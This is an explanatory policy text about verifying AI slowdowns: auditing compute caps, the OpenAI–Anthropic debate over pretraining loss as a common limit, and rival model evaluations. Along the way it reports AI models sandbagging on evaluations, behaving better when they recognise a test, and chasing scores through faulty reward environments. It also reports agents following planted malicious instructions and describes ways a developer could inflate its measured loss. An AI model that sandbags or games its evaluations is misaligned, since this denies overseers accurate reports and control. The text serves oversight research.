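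The conversion ratio can change the reported share without any change in the work. Suppose the company does all its capabilities work on 125,000 of the newer chips. If each counts as two H100s, the share is 20 percent, but if each counts as three, it is 24 percent. If the company instead does the same amount of work on 250,000 H100s, the share is 20 percent at the lower ratio and 16 percent at the higher one. A company could use either ratio honestly, because a new chip may be three times as fast as an H100 at one task and twice as fast at another. Rivals would have to agree on the ratios before they knew which companies each ratio would favor.

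### Where capabilities research ends

The sorting step is harder to reduce to a formula. Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities compute if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even when the work also improves safety. They admit they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact line matters little, provided that no work counted as non-capabilities can improve capabilities much.

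Suppose a team at the invented company uses 12.6 million GPU-hours, 3 percent of the total, to train a programming model to stop faking its test results. The model becomes safer because it deceives its users less often, and more capable because more of its programs work. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, the whole project counts as capabilities research. A company already at a 20 percent cap would have to cancel other research to make room for the project, and might well cancel the project instead. If the rule classified projects by the team's purpose, this one would fall outside the cap, but every team would have a reason to describe its purpose as safety.

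In a second case, a team spends 4.2 million GPU-hours testing whether a new model could carry out AI research by itself. The test leaves the model unchanged, so the company reports it as non-capabilities work. A month later, another team trains the next model on the tasks that this one failed. An auditor could see from the log that the test transcripts had fed into training, and could correct the earlier report. But if researchers only read the results and thought of a better training method, the log would contain no record of that. The European Commission's counting rules exclude lessons learnt by people, perhaps because nobody could measure them.

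The strict rule is probably better for rivals who distrust each other, because auditors can judge effects more easily than motives. But it disadvantages safety research that happens to be useful. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to reach a related result, that committing to fixed shares of compute before anyone knows which safety techniques will work does little harm unless safety work also advances capability.

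Even a perfect classification would not show how seriously a company takes safety. In discussing its own figures, Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

### How much error an audit would leave

Dean and Larsen judge that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have a strong incentive to cheat. Executives could lie, or staff could conspire without their leaders' knowledge. Teams could also drift into convenient choices without planning to deceive, such as relying on another company's compute or labelling doubtful projects favourably. Dean and Larsen would therefore have each company state explicitly that it was doing neither.

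Larsen and Dean argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even under significant pressure. For now, this figure is a reasoned guess based on their own analysis of how a company might cheat and how well the extra measures would stop it. A week earlier, Lifland was still describing the system as something to set up, so there was no record of past audits to test the figure against. Larsen and Dean also say that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

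The size of the possible error depends on what the 6 percent is a percentage of. If it means six percentage points of the company's total compute, a reported share of 20 percent could be as high as 26 percent. At 26 percent, the invented company would have 25.2 million more GPU-hours for capabilities than it reported, 30 percent more than an honest rival of the same size. By Greenblatt's formula, with labour unchanged, its research would run at 66 percent of the old speed instead of 58 percent, so most of the slowdown would remain. If the error is 6 percent of the capabilities figure, the difference is only 5 million GPU-hours and few rivals would care.

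The published sample of 30 projects can reveal extensive mislabelling. Suppose the company reports 11 percent of its compute as non-capabilities research, but six of those 11 points are really capabilities work. The chance that 30 random picks miss all the mislabelled work is (5/11)^30, or less than one in ten billion. This assumes that a reader can recognise such a project from its description, which the borderline cases make doubtful. The sample also doesn't cover customer requests or compute missing from the log.

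Auditors would need evidence from outside the company to find compute missing from the log. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a method for estimating how much compute each of five leading developers uses. This differs from how much each developer owns, because some rent most of their chips from cloud companies. Auditors could check rented compute against the cloud company's own billing records.

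Reading the logs would also be expensive. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of how OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and METR used AI to read them. It spent roughly $400,000 and repeatedly had to ask OpenAI for more capacity, but still doubted some of what the AI reported. An auditor checking a whole company every two weeks would have far more to read. A rival might also object if the audited company's own models did the reading.

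### What a financial auditor's opinion assures

Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the reports in the safety frameworks that California already requires, and move them as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the figures much more carefully themselves.

In a financial audit, managers prepare the accounts and remain responsible for them. The auditor tests samples of transactions, examines the company's internal controls and asks banks to confirm balances, then gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair "in all material respects". The opinion offers reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. An error is material if it could change an investor's decision, and auditors often start with a threshold of 5 percent of pre-tax profit.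 A clean opinion does not assure investors that the company is well run or that nobody has committed fraud. An auditor who can't get enough evidence can qualify the opinion or decline to give one.

An audit opinion on a compute report would be similarly narrow. It could give a rival assurance that the published split was correct to within a stated margin, under stated definitions. The company's models could still be unsafe, and its progress might not have slowed, because a company may discover more with less compute.

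Financial auditors also have detailed standards for when a sale counts as income, but no comparable standard defines capabilities research. They can check most payments against the other party's books. A compute auditor could confirm with a cloud company that a developer rented 100,000 chips, but often only the developer's log shows what the chips were doing.

Auditors find it easier to confirm that recorded items exist than to prove that nothing is missing. The American energy company Enron kept large debts in outside partnerships, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts until shortly before the company collapsed in 2001. Compute auditors face the same problem because a company under a compute cap gains by leaving computing power out of its reports. After Enron, Congress made chief executives personally certify their accounts, with penalties for false certification, and created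 a public board to inspect auditors. Investors trust audited accounts partly because of those penalties, and nobody has yet created similar ones for compute reports.

A company normally pays its own financial auditor. Investors accept this, but a competitor that has to hold back its own research may not. Lifland would like the audits to have government support, which might help when the companies are in the same country.

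### The companies' own figures, and objections

Anthropic published figures of this kind two months before the proposal. In the week of July 13–20, safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute, and AI-driven research used about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. In Dean and Larsen's example, non-capabilities research also uses about 6 percent of research compute before the cap, or 4 of the 68 percentage points that go to research. After the cap, it uses 11 of 30, or 37 percent.

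Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated a slowdown. Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators, who are to monitor these numbers. The July figures cover a single week and use Anthropic's own definitions. They are shares of research compute, so they don't show how much of the company's total compute goes to capabilities.

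*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, calls for legislation that includes auditing, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, would rather block the internal use of new models than reallocate compute. The AI Futures Project replied to him on the forum LessWrong with *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), which rates compute caps as about equal to such restrictions or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a deployment lag has more effect in the long term. Leaving politics aside, elifland and romeo would combine the two; otherwise, they would support whichever was more feasible.

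Another objection, based on Gan's model, concerns where compute for safety should come from. In the model, a regulator can take it from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers and doing most of the safety work early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk is lower. Of the tested rules that also cut capability research, the best lowered the probability by less than one additional percentage point. Dean and Larsen's example instead moves compute from capabilities to customers. But Gan's regulator must meet a deadline for every capability milestone, which rules out the kind of long delay Dean and Larsen hope to achieve.

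In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the political scientist Anton Leicht (2026) complained that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to implement it. He wrote that policymakers would turn to one of the "many flawed mechanisms" already proposed if nobody developed something better. Dean and Larsen's proposal is at least specific enough for others to criticise.

In December, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill that would limit the share of compute the largest developers can spend on frontier research, starting in April 2027, but it does not specify the percentage. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27*, and their group has advised one of its sponsors, but they consider its verification too weak and too slow. Each developer could choose how to count its operations and which chips to assign to research, so it could pick the combination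 that gave the lowest share. Developers would also have to report how they divide their compute, but independent verification of those reports would start only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit, and competitors would have to trust each other's figures.

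## The OpenAI and Anthropic exchange over pretraining loss as a common measure

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published the pretraining loss of their models, a figure that AI developers had guarded closely, and argued in public over whether to base a common limit on it. Each company tested only its own models, so this was not a jointly commissioned measurement, but it is the closest that competing developers have come to negotiating one. Jakub Pachocki wrote for OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, wrote for Anthropic. Both had signed the July statement on pacing, according to Fortune (2026).

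### OpenAI's figures and the proposed limits

OpenAI posted first, on November 22. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) treated a language model as a compressor, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space. He argued that progress on compression is the key to understanding advances in AI, and that developers should therefore compare their models by loss. He admitted that publishing the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but thought the urgent need for shared safety measures justified it.

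OpenAI tested its base models, which have been pretrained but not yet put through reinforcement learning, on held-out code from its own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of e^(−0.99), or 37 percent. The probability is 40 percent at a loss of 0.91 and 47 percent at 0.76.

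Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but wrote that he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects chain-of-thought monitoring, one of the main safety methods, to get weaker. Developers currently monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. He therefore proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, and would then set the next limit.

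Pachocki named four weaknesses himself, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list as follows:

- Losses are difficult to compare across companies.
- A loss figure doesn't correspond to any particular danger that a company could act on.
- Loss misses improvements made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss that any model could reach.

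The floor exists because no model can predict everything in a text, such as a random password in a piece of code. OpenAI's loss fell from 0.902 for its o3 model to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the floor is 0.6, that fall covered almost half of the possible improvement, but if the floor is 0.2, it covered only a fifth. The same figures could therefore mean that pretraining is nearly exhausted or that most of the progress is still to come.

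*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Altman called the post "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile". Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers the AI industry, called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own figures. Another commentator, Nathan Calvin, suspected that Anthropic had already shown such figures to METR for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had redacted from that report most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

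### How fast OpenAI's loss is falling

The time available for agreeing on a limit depends on how soon developers will reach it. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR and fitted a line with one bend to the losses of the released models. On this line, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

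OpenAI would take about five months to get from Astra's 0.761 to 0.70 at the faster rate, and almost three years at the slower one. An internal model from November, which Cotra and colleagues left out of the fit, had already reached 0.732, almost halfway to 0.70.

The bend is less certain than it looks. OpenAI published only 13 data points, and the steep part of the curve rests on a few of them. The test set was also small, as OpenAI acknowledged. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape was an artefact of the measurement, partly because newer models train more heavily on code and OpenAI tested them on code. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If OpenAI did not correct for the change, the early part of the curve may be too flat or too steep.

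gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a simpler explanation, and criticises METR for leaving it out. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account the sudden fall is mostly a company catching up, and it won't continue at the same rate. The average since GPT-4 came out in March 2023 is about 0.04 a year, which would put 0.70 about a year and a half away.

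Capability scores did not accelerate as sharply as loss. METR hypothesized in a December 5 note that this gap arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Many capability tests let a model reason in writing before it answers, but a loss test does not let it do so before predicting the next token. If the hypothesis is right, a company could improve its base models quickly without a matching jump in their capability scores.

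### Kaplan's three objections

Anthropic answered on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) praised Pachocki's post and released Anthropic's loss curve in return. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

Loss does not register what a model learns in reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The most detailed account of his figures is 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet:

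| Model | Developer | Loss on the developer's own test | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.243 | 177.4 |
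| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August | Anthropic | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model, November | Anthropic | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher, about as much as the best models gain in a year. A pretraining loss limit of 0.89 in 2025 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 was 12 points more capable.

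That comparison is a little unfair to Pachocki, because o3 had gone through extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning and GPT-4.5 had not. He wants to limit the base models that developers start from, and GPT-4.5 might have overtaken o3 with the same later training. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a better idea of how much progress a cap on loss would miss. It studied 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose base models anyone can test. Among models with the same loss, newer ones gained 6.9 points a year on Epoch's index, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If the leading closed models behave the same way, a cap on loss would slow progress by half at most. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially since a cap would push developers to put more effort into whatever it didn't limit.

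Kaplan also thinks developers could raise their loss at almost no disadvantage to themselves, because customers don't pay for a low loss. Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to the network towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss, and they could change that schedule. They could also add other training objectives, or use a method that doesn't predict the next token at all. The model could still be just as good after reinforcement learning.

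Larsen and colleagues give the cruder example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. A developer could also raise the loss less obviously by training its model to give one token in every hundred a probability e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times too low. This adds 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 to the average, so a loss of 0.76 becomes 0.86. An auditor who looked at the loss on each token would soon notice. Larsen and colleagues worry more about cases where nobody can say what counts as cheating, such as when a company changes its training objective for reasons of its own. They want auditors to read the training code and data, and to give models they find suspicious extra training to bring out any abilities the company has hidden.

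Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on loss could make AI more dangerous, because developers would take smaller base models and train them more heavily with reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has linked some recent misbehaviour to faulty ones. Kaplan compared four models that went through later training together. On an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, which has the strongest base model, scored 2.67.

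Kaplan admits that four models from one company are weak evidence. Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it was being audited. Pachocki, by contrast, is concerned that stronger base models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan agrees, but replies that the models used as monitors will also improve. The two companies therefore disagree about which stage of training is more dangerous, and better loss data won't settle that.

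### What Anthropic would measure instead

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability indices, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He argues that an index is harder to manipulate than loss because a company that wants a low score has to sell a worse product or lie about how good its product is.

This is only partly convincing, because a company could also lower its score through weak elicitation, and it would be hard to prove that it did so deliberately. Anthropic's own comparison shows the difficulty. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models as the public gets them, which may explain part of Fable 5.2's three-point lead over Astra. OpenAI would have good reason to refuse a limit based on an index that Anthropic calculates.

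The measures of AI-driven research go back to September, when Anthropic published three measurements and invited other developers to adopt them. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains the reasons for each:

- **AI-led research.** Anthropic estimates how much of its research and development AI performs, and distinguishes work in which AI collaborates with people from work that AI leads. An AI leads when it makes the more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take.
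- **Oversight of agents.** One AI agent can hand dozens of tasks to others, so Anthropic measures how well people can oversee these agents and intervene in what they do.
- **Compute allocation.** Anthropic considers compute one of the easiest inputs to verify, and its July figures for safety work came from this measurement.

Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development. That share does not measure the speed of research. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and the rest took as long as before, the company would work 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. But Claude also helps with the work that people lead, so the real figure could be much higher. A rival would also want to know who decided which projects Claude had led. Inspectors can count chips, but a threshold of, say, 50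 percent AI-led research would depend on thousands of such judgements by the company's own staff or models.

Kaplan relies on two safeguards to make the measures credible. Both companies have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who would test unreleased models with access similar to an employee's. He also supports a cooling-off period of some days before a company uses a new model for capabilities research. Checking this would require little more than a date and a record of who used the model.

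Two days before Kaplan's reply, Larsen and colleagues judged the loss proposal more favourably. They would welcome even a simple limit if a reasonable third party adjudicated it, and noted that Pachocki had not named an adjudicator. But they suspect that today's base models may already be good enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone. They also expect a software overhang to grow while the limit is in force. Their support carries some weight because their organisation, the AI Futures Project, has a competing proposal for compute caps.

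### Why the two curves cannot be compared

Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 and Astra's loss of 0.761 do not show which model predicts text better. The companies used different test data and different units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared, as Kaplan notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The test data matters because code that follows strict conventions is easier to predict than conversation, and a company's own code may resemble its training data.

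Anthropic's loss fell by 11 percent between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, while OpenAI's fell by only about 1 percent between GPT-4 and o3, or 4 percent if the larger GPT-4.5 is the end point. After that, both companies' released models improved by about 15 percent. This fits gw's view that OpenAI had stalled and then caught up, but the support is weak because using percentages removes the difference in units but not the effect of each test's unknown lowest achievable loss.

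Loss per token also depends on how a model splits text. A model that uses shorter tokens makes more predictions, and each is easier on average because it covers fewer characters. Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A limit on loss per token would therefore make Anthropic's models appear closer to the limit than they really were. Defenders of Pachocki's post replied that he had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference in tokens was easy. Davidmanheim answered that a company acting in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why a rule needs adjusting to be fair.

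The usual adjustment is to divide by bytes instead of tokens. A byte is a unit of computer storage, and a letter of plain English takes up one. With natural logarithms,

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

where ln 2, about 0.693, converts natural logarithms into bits. Suppose North and South, the invented companies from earlier, test their models on the same text of 10 million bytes:

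| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Number of tokens | 2.5 million | 4 million |
| Total loss | 2.0 million | 2.2 million |
| Bits per byte | 0.289 | 0.317 |

South has the lower loss per token, but North's model predicts the text better. If the companies had agreed not to go below 0.60 per token, only South would have to stop. North could also move further above the limit by switching to longer tokens. If these split the text into 2 million pieces and its model predicted the text equally well, its loss per token would rise to 1.00, while its bits per byte would stay at 0.289.

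The conversion leaves some smaller differences. A model that sees more of the preceding text predicts better, so both models need the same amount of context, measured in bytes. Most tokenizers can also split a text in several ways, and testers normally count only one of them, which makes the measured loss slightly too high. The companies would have to allow a margin of error for this.

### A sealed test on common text

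Bits per byte provide a common unit for loss, but the developers would also need to test their models on the same text. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could make a common dataset fairly easily. Ivanov has done something similar for open models, using text newer than any model's training data and a measure that does not depend on the tokenizer. His three mixtures, of web text, code and miscellaneous material, gave similar results, but individual datasets agreed less well, so a joint test should draw on several kinds of text.

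The leading companies' base models are secret, so they would need a more elaborate procedure:

1. **Collect the text.** The companies agree on the mixture. A neutral operator gathers text written after all their training data, and each company can add an equal amount of its own unpublished code.
2. **Seal it.** The operator publishes a hash of the dataset and keeps the contents offline. Nobody can then train on the text or replace it unnoticed.
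3. **Register the model.** When pretraining ends, each company records a hash of its base model's parameters. The companies must define this moment beforehand, because a developer could otherwise move the last part of pretraining into the next stage.
4. **Run the test.** The operator takes the text to each company and runs it through the registered model on machines with no outside connection. The model never leaves the building.
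5. **Exchange the results.** The operator releases all the scores at once, in bits per byte.
6. **Retire the text.** The operator keeps an unused part for an umpire and publishes the rest, so that anyone can test open models on it.

The operator must also check that it tested the right model, because a company could register a weak one and build its product from another. Later training starts from the base model's parameters, so the operator could compare them with the finished product's. It could also give the base model a little extra training on similar text, as Larsen and colleagues suggest, and see whether the loss falls suspiciously fast. A zero-knowledge proof of the model's score could spare a company from giving the operator direct access, but the company would see the test text while producing the proof.

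Retiring the text creates another problem, because the next text may be easier or harder to predict. The operator could run an old open-weight model on both texts and adjust the limit. Suppose the old model scores 0.50 bits per byte on the first text and 0.52 on the second, and the limit on the first was 0.30. Raising the limit in proportion gives 0.312, while adding the difference gives 0.32. A model that scored 0.315 would breach the limit under the second rule but not the first, so the companies need to choose a rule before the test.

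OpenAI and Anthropic published losses in different units, measured on different texts, so neither company knows whose base model is better at predicting text. This is an advantage in such a negotiation, because they could still agree on a method and a limit before finding out which of them would have to stop first.

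## Rivals testing each other's models

A shared test of pretraining loss would show how well two base models predict the same text, but regulators and customers care more about what a finished model can do. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's finished models in 2025, and a US government centre regularly tests Chinese models. The results of such tests often differ from the developer's own, even when neither side has made a mistake.

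### Why the score depends on the tester

How well a test elicits a model's capabilities can depend on details as small as the wording of a prompt. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Z.ai recommends a prompt that asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without that prompt.

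Such details matter more when a model works as an agent, taking many steps with software tools. An agent needs a scaffold, a program that carries out its commands and returns the results. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets (limits on how much text a model may produce).

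Testers also have to decide how many attempts to allow. If one success is enough and the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds one time in ten scores 10 percent with one attempt and 65 percent with ten.

Leaked test questions raise scores instead. If a model has memorised the answers to 30 percent of the questions and can solve 60 percent of the rest, it scores 72 percent. A tester using new questions of the same difficulty would measure 60 percent.

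The model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI acknowledges that this has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that models deliberately underperformed, often called sandbagging, in some of OpenAI's tests.

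In 2024, the evaluator Apollo Research measured this effect by giving models multiplication problems along with a document warning that a score above 50 percent would lead the developer to remove some of their abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 99 percent of the problems when it had a reason to do well and 34 percent when it had a reason to do badly.

Testers have trouble telling whether a model is weak or has been trained to underperform. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, an experiment involving the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), one team trained some models to underperform, and another team could not reliably identify them. Training a model on a single correct solution did reveal the hidden ability, but a rival can use this method only if the developer lets it train the model or has published the model's parameters.

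### DeepSeek V4 Pro, two months behind or eight

In 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek published test results that put its V4 Pro model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) tested the model in April and found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

Most of the disagreement came from the choice of tests. CAISI used nine, and on six of them V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.6. The first row below averages those six:

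| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six public tests of programming, science and mathematics | 87.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles that few outsiders have seen | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench, CAISI's private programming test | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek's report did not include the last three tests. V4 Pro may have seen some of the public questions in training, which would inflate its scores on them. The public tests may also be too easy to separate good models, since all three models scored above 90 percent on the mathematics tests. Or V4 Pro may be worse at the skills the other tests measure. CAISI's scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

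To turn the scores into a delay in months, CAISI gave each model an ability and each task a difficulty, related by a formula of the same form as Chatbot Arena's, with a task in place of the second model. V4 Pro's ability was 800, Opus 4.6's was 999 and GPT-5.5's was 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent. CAISI then compared V4 Pro's ability with the trend among leading American models.

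The calculation gives equal weight to five subjects: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Different weights would give a different delay. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched an American model from December in overall ability, but one from February in hacking.

CAISI did several things that should make its result harder for DeepSeek to dismiss. It fixed its set of tests before seeing the results and used the settings DeepSeek recommends. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, so a faulty installation probably didn't lower the model's scores. DeepSeek could still object that an American agency chose the tests and wrote PortBench, which outsiders can't inspect.

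### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results together in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The tests focused more on how the models behave, such as whether they help with crimes or deceive users, than on how capable they are.

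Each company relaxed some of its models' external safeguards because those safeguards would have blocked parts of the tests. OpenAI (2025) accessed the Claude models through a public interface and usually left reasoning enabled. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* describes the arrangement as special access to versions with fewer safeguards.

According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models appeared seriously misaligned. Anthropic found that o3 was the most robust of OpenAI's models, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

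OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at putting the developer's instructions above a user's. In its tests for false statements, they refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more false statements. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall.

The model o4-mini did well in OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, but fairly badly in Anthropic's tests of cooperation with misuse. Both results may be right, because a model can resist jailbreaks and still give too much help with harmful requests that are made plainly.

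OpenAI said it was not aiming for an exact comparison, since each company knows its own models better and has different access to them, and VentureBeat reports that neither company intended one. OpenAI's report contains two good examples of how a company's tests can favour one side.

OpenAI tested whether users could talk Claude models out of their instructions by replaying conversations that its testers had designed to defeat particular OpenAI models. The Claude models did very well, but they may have had different weaknesses that nobody had looked for.

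The second concerns the grading, which was biased in the opposite direction. An automated grader scored the Claude models' answers to the jailbreak prompts slightly below those of o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff then read many of the answers and concluded that grading errors caused most of the gap. One prompt asked how a landlord could hide his reasons for rejecting elderly and disabled tenants. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused bluntly, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful ways to screen tenants and explained fair housing law.

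A grader biased toward one style of refusal can give equally safe models very different scores. Suppose two models each give harmful answers 5 percent of the time, and the grader catches all of them. If it also wrongly fails 2 percent of one model's safe answers and 8 percent of the other's, their apparent failure rates are 6.9 and 12.6 percent. OpenAI's staff corrected an error that had made their own company look better, but a competitor could not count on such a correction if a product launch depended on the score.

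Neither company had agreed to act on the results. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings broadly matched its own research priorities, and that GPT-5, which it had released in the meantime, did better in several areas where Anthropic had found weaknesses. Both points made the criticism easy to accept. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking Anthropic's terms of service and cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told TechCrunch that the two events were unrelated.

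In the closest parallel from 2026, Anthropic (2026) looked for harmful behaviour by AI agents in its own models and in models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Anthropic chose the simulations, and the other developers did not test Claude in return.

### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, was openly political. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." President Trump's AI plan had instructed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models.

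The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8 percent. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

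Lutnick's comments gave Chinese developers a reason to distrust CAISI, but its later findings have not all favoured American companies. In 2025 it found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than comparable American ones, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven tests. It also reported that none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

In July 2026 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together with AISI. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two hacking tests:

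- **ExploitBench.** The model gets a version of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, with a known flaw, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. There are 41 flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of attack. The strongest American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.
- **The Last Ones.** The model attacks a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best models tested earlier had completed it six and seven times.

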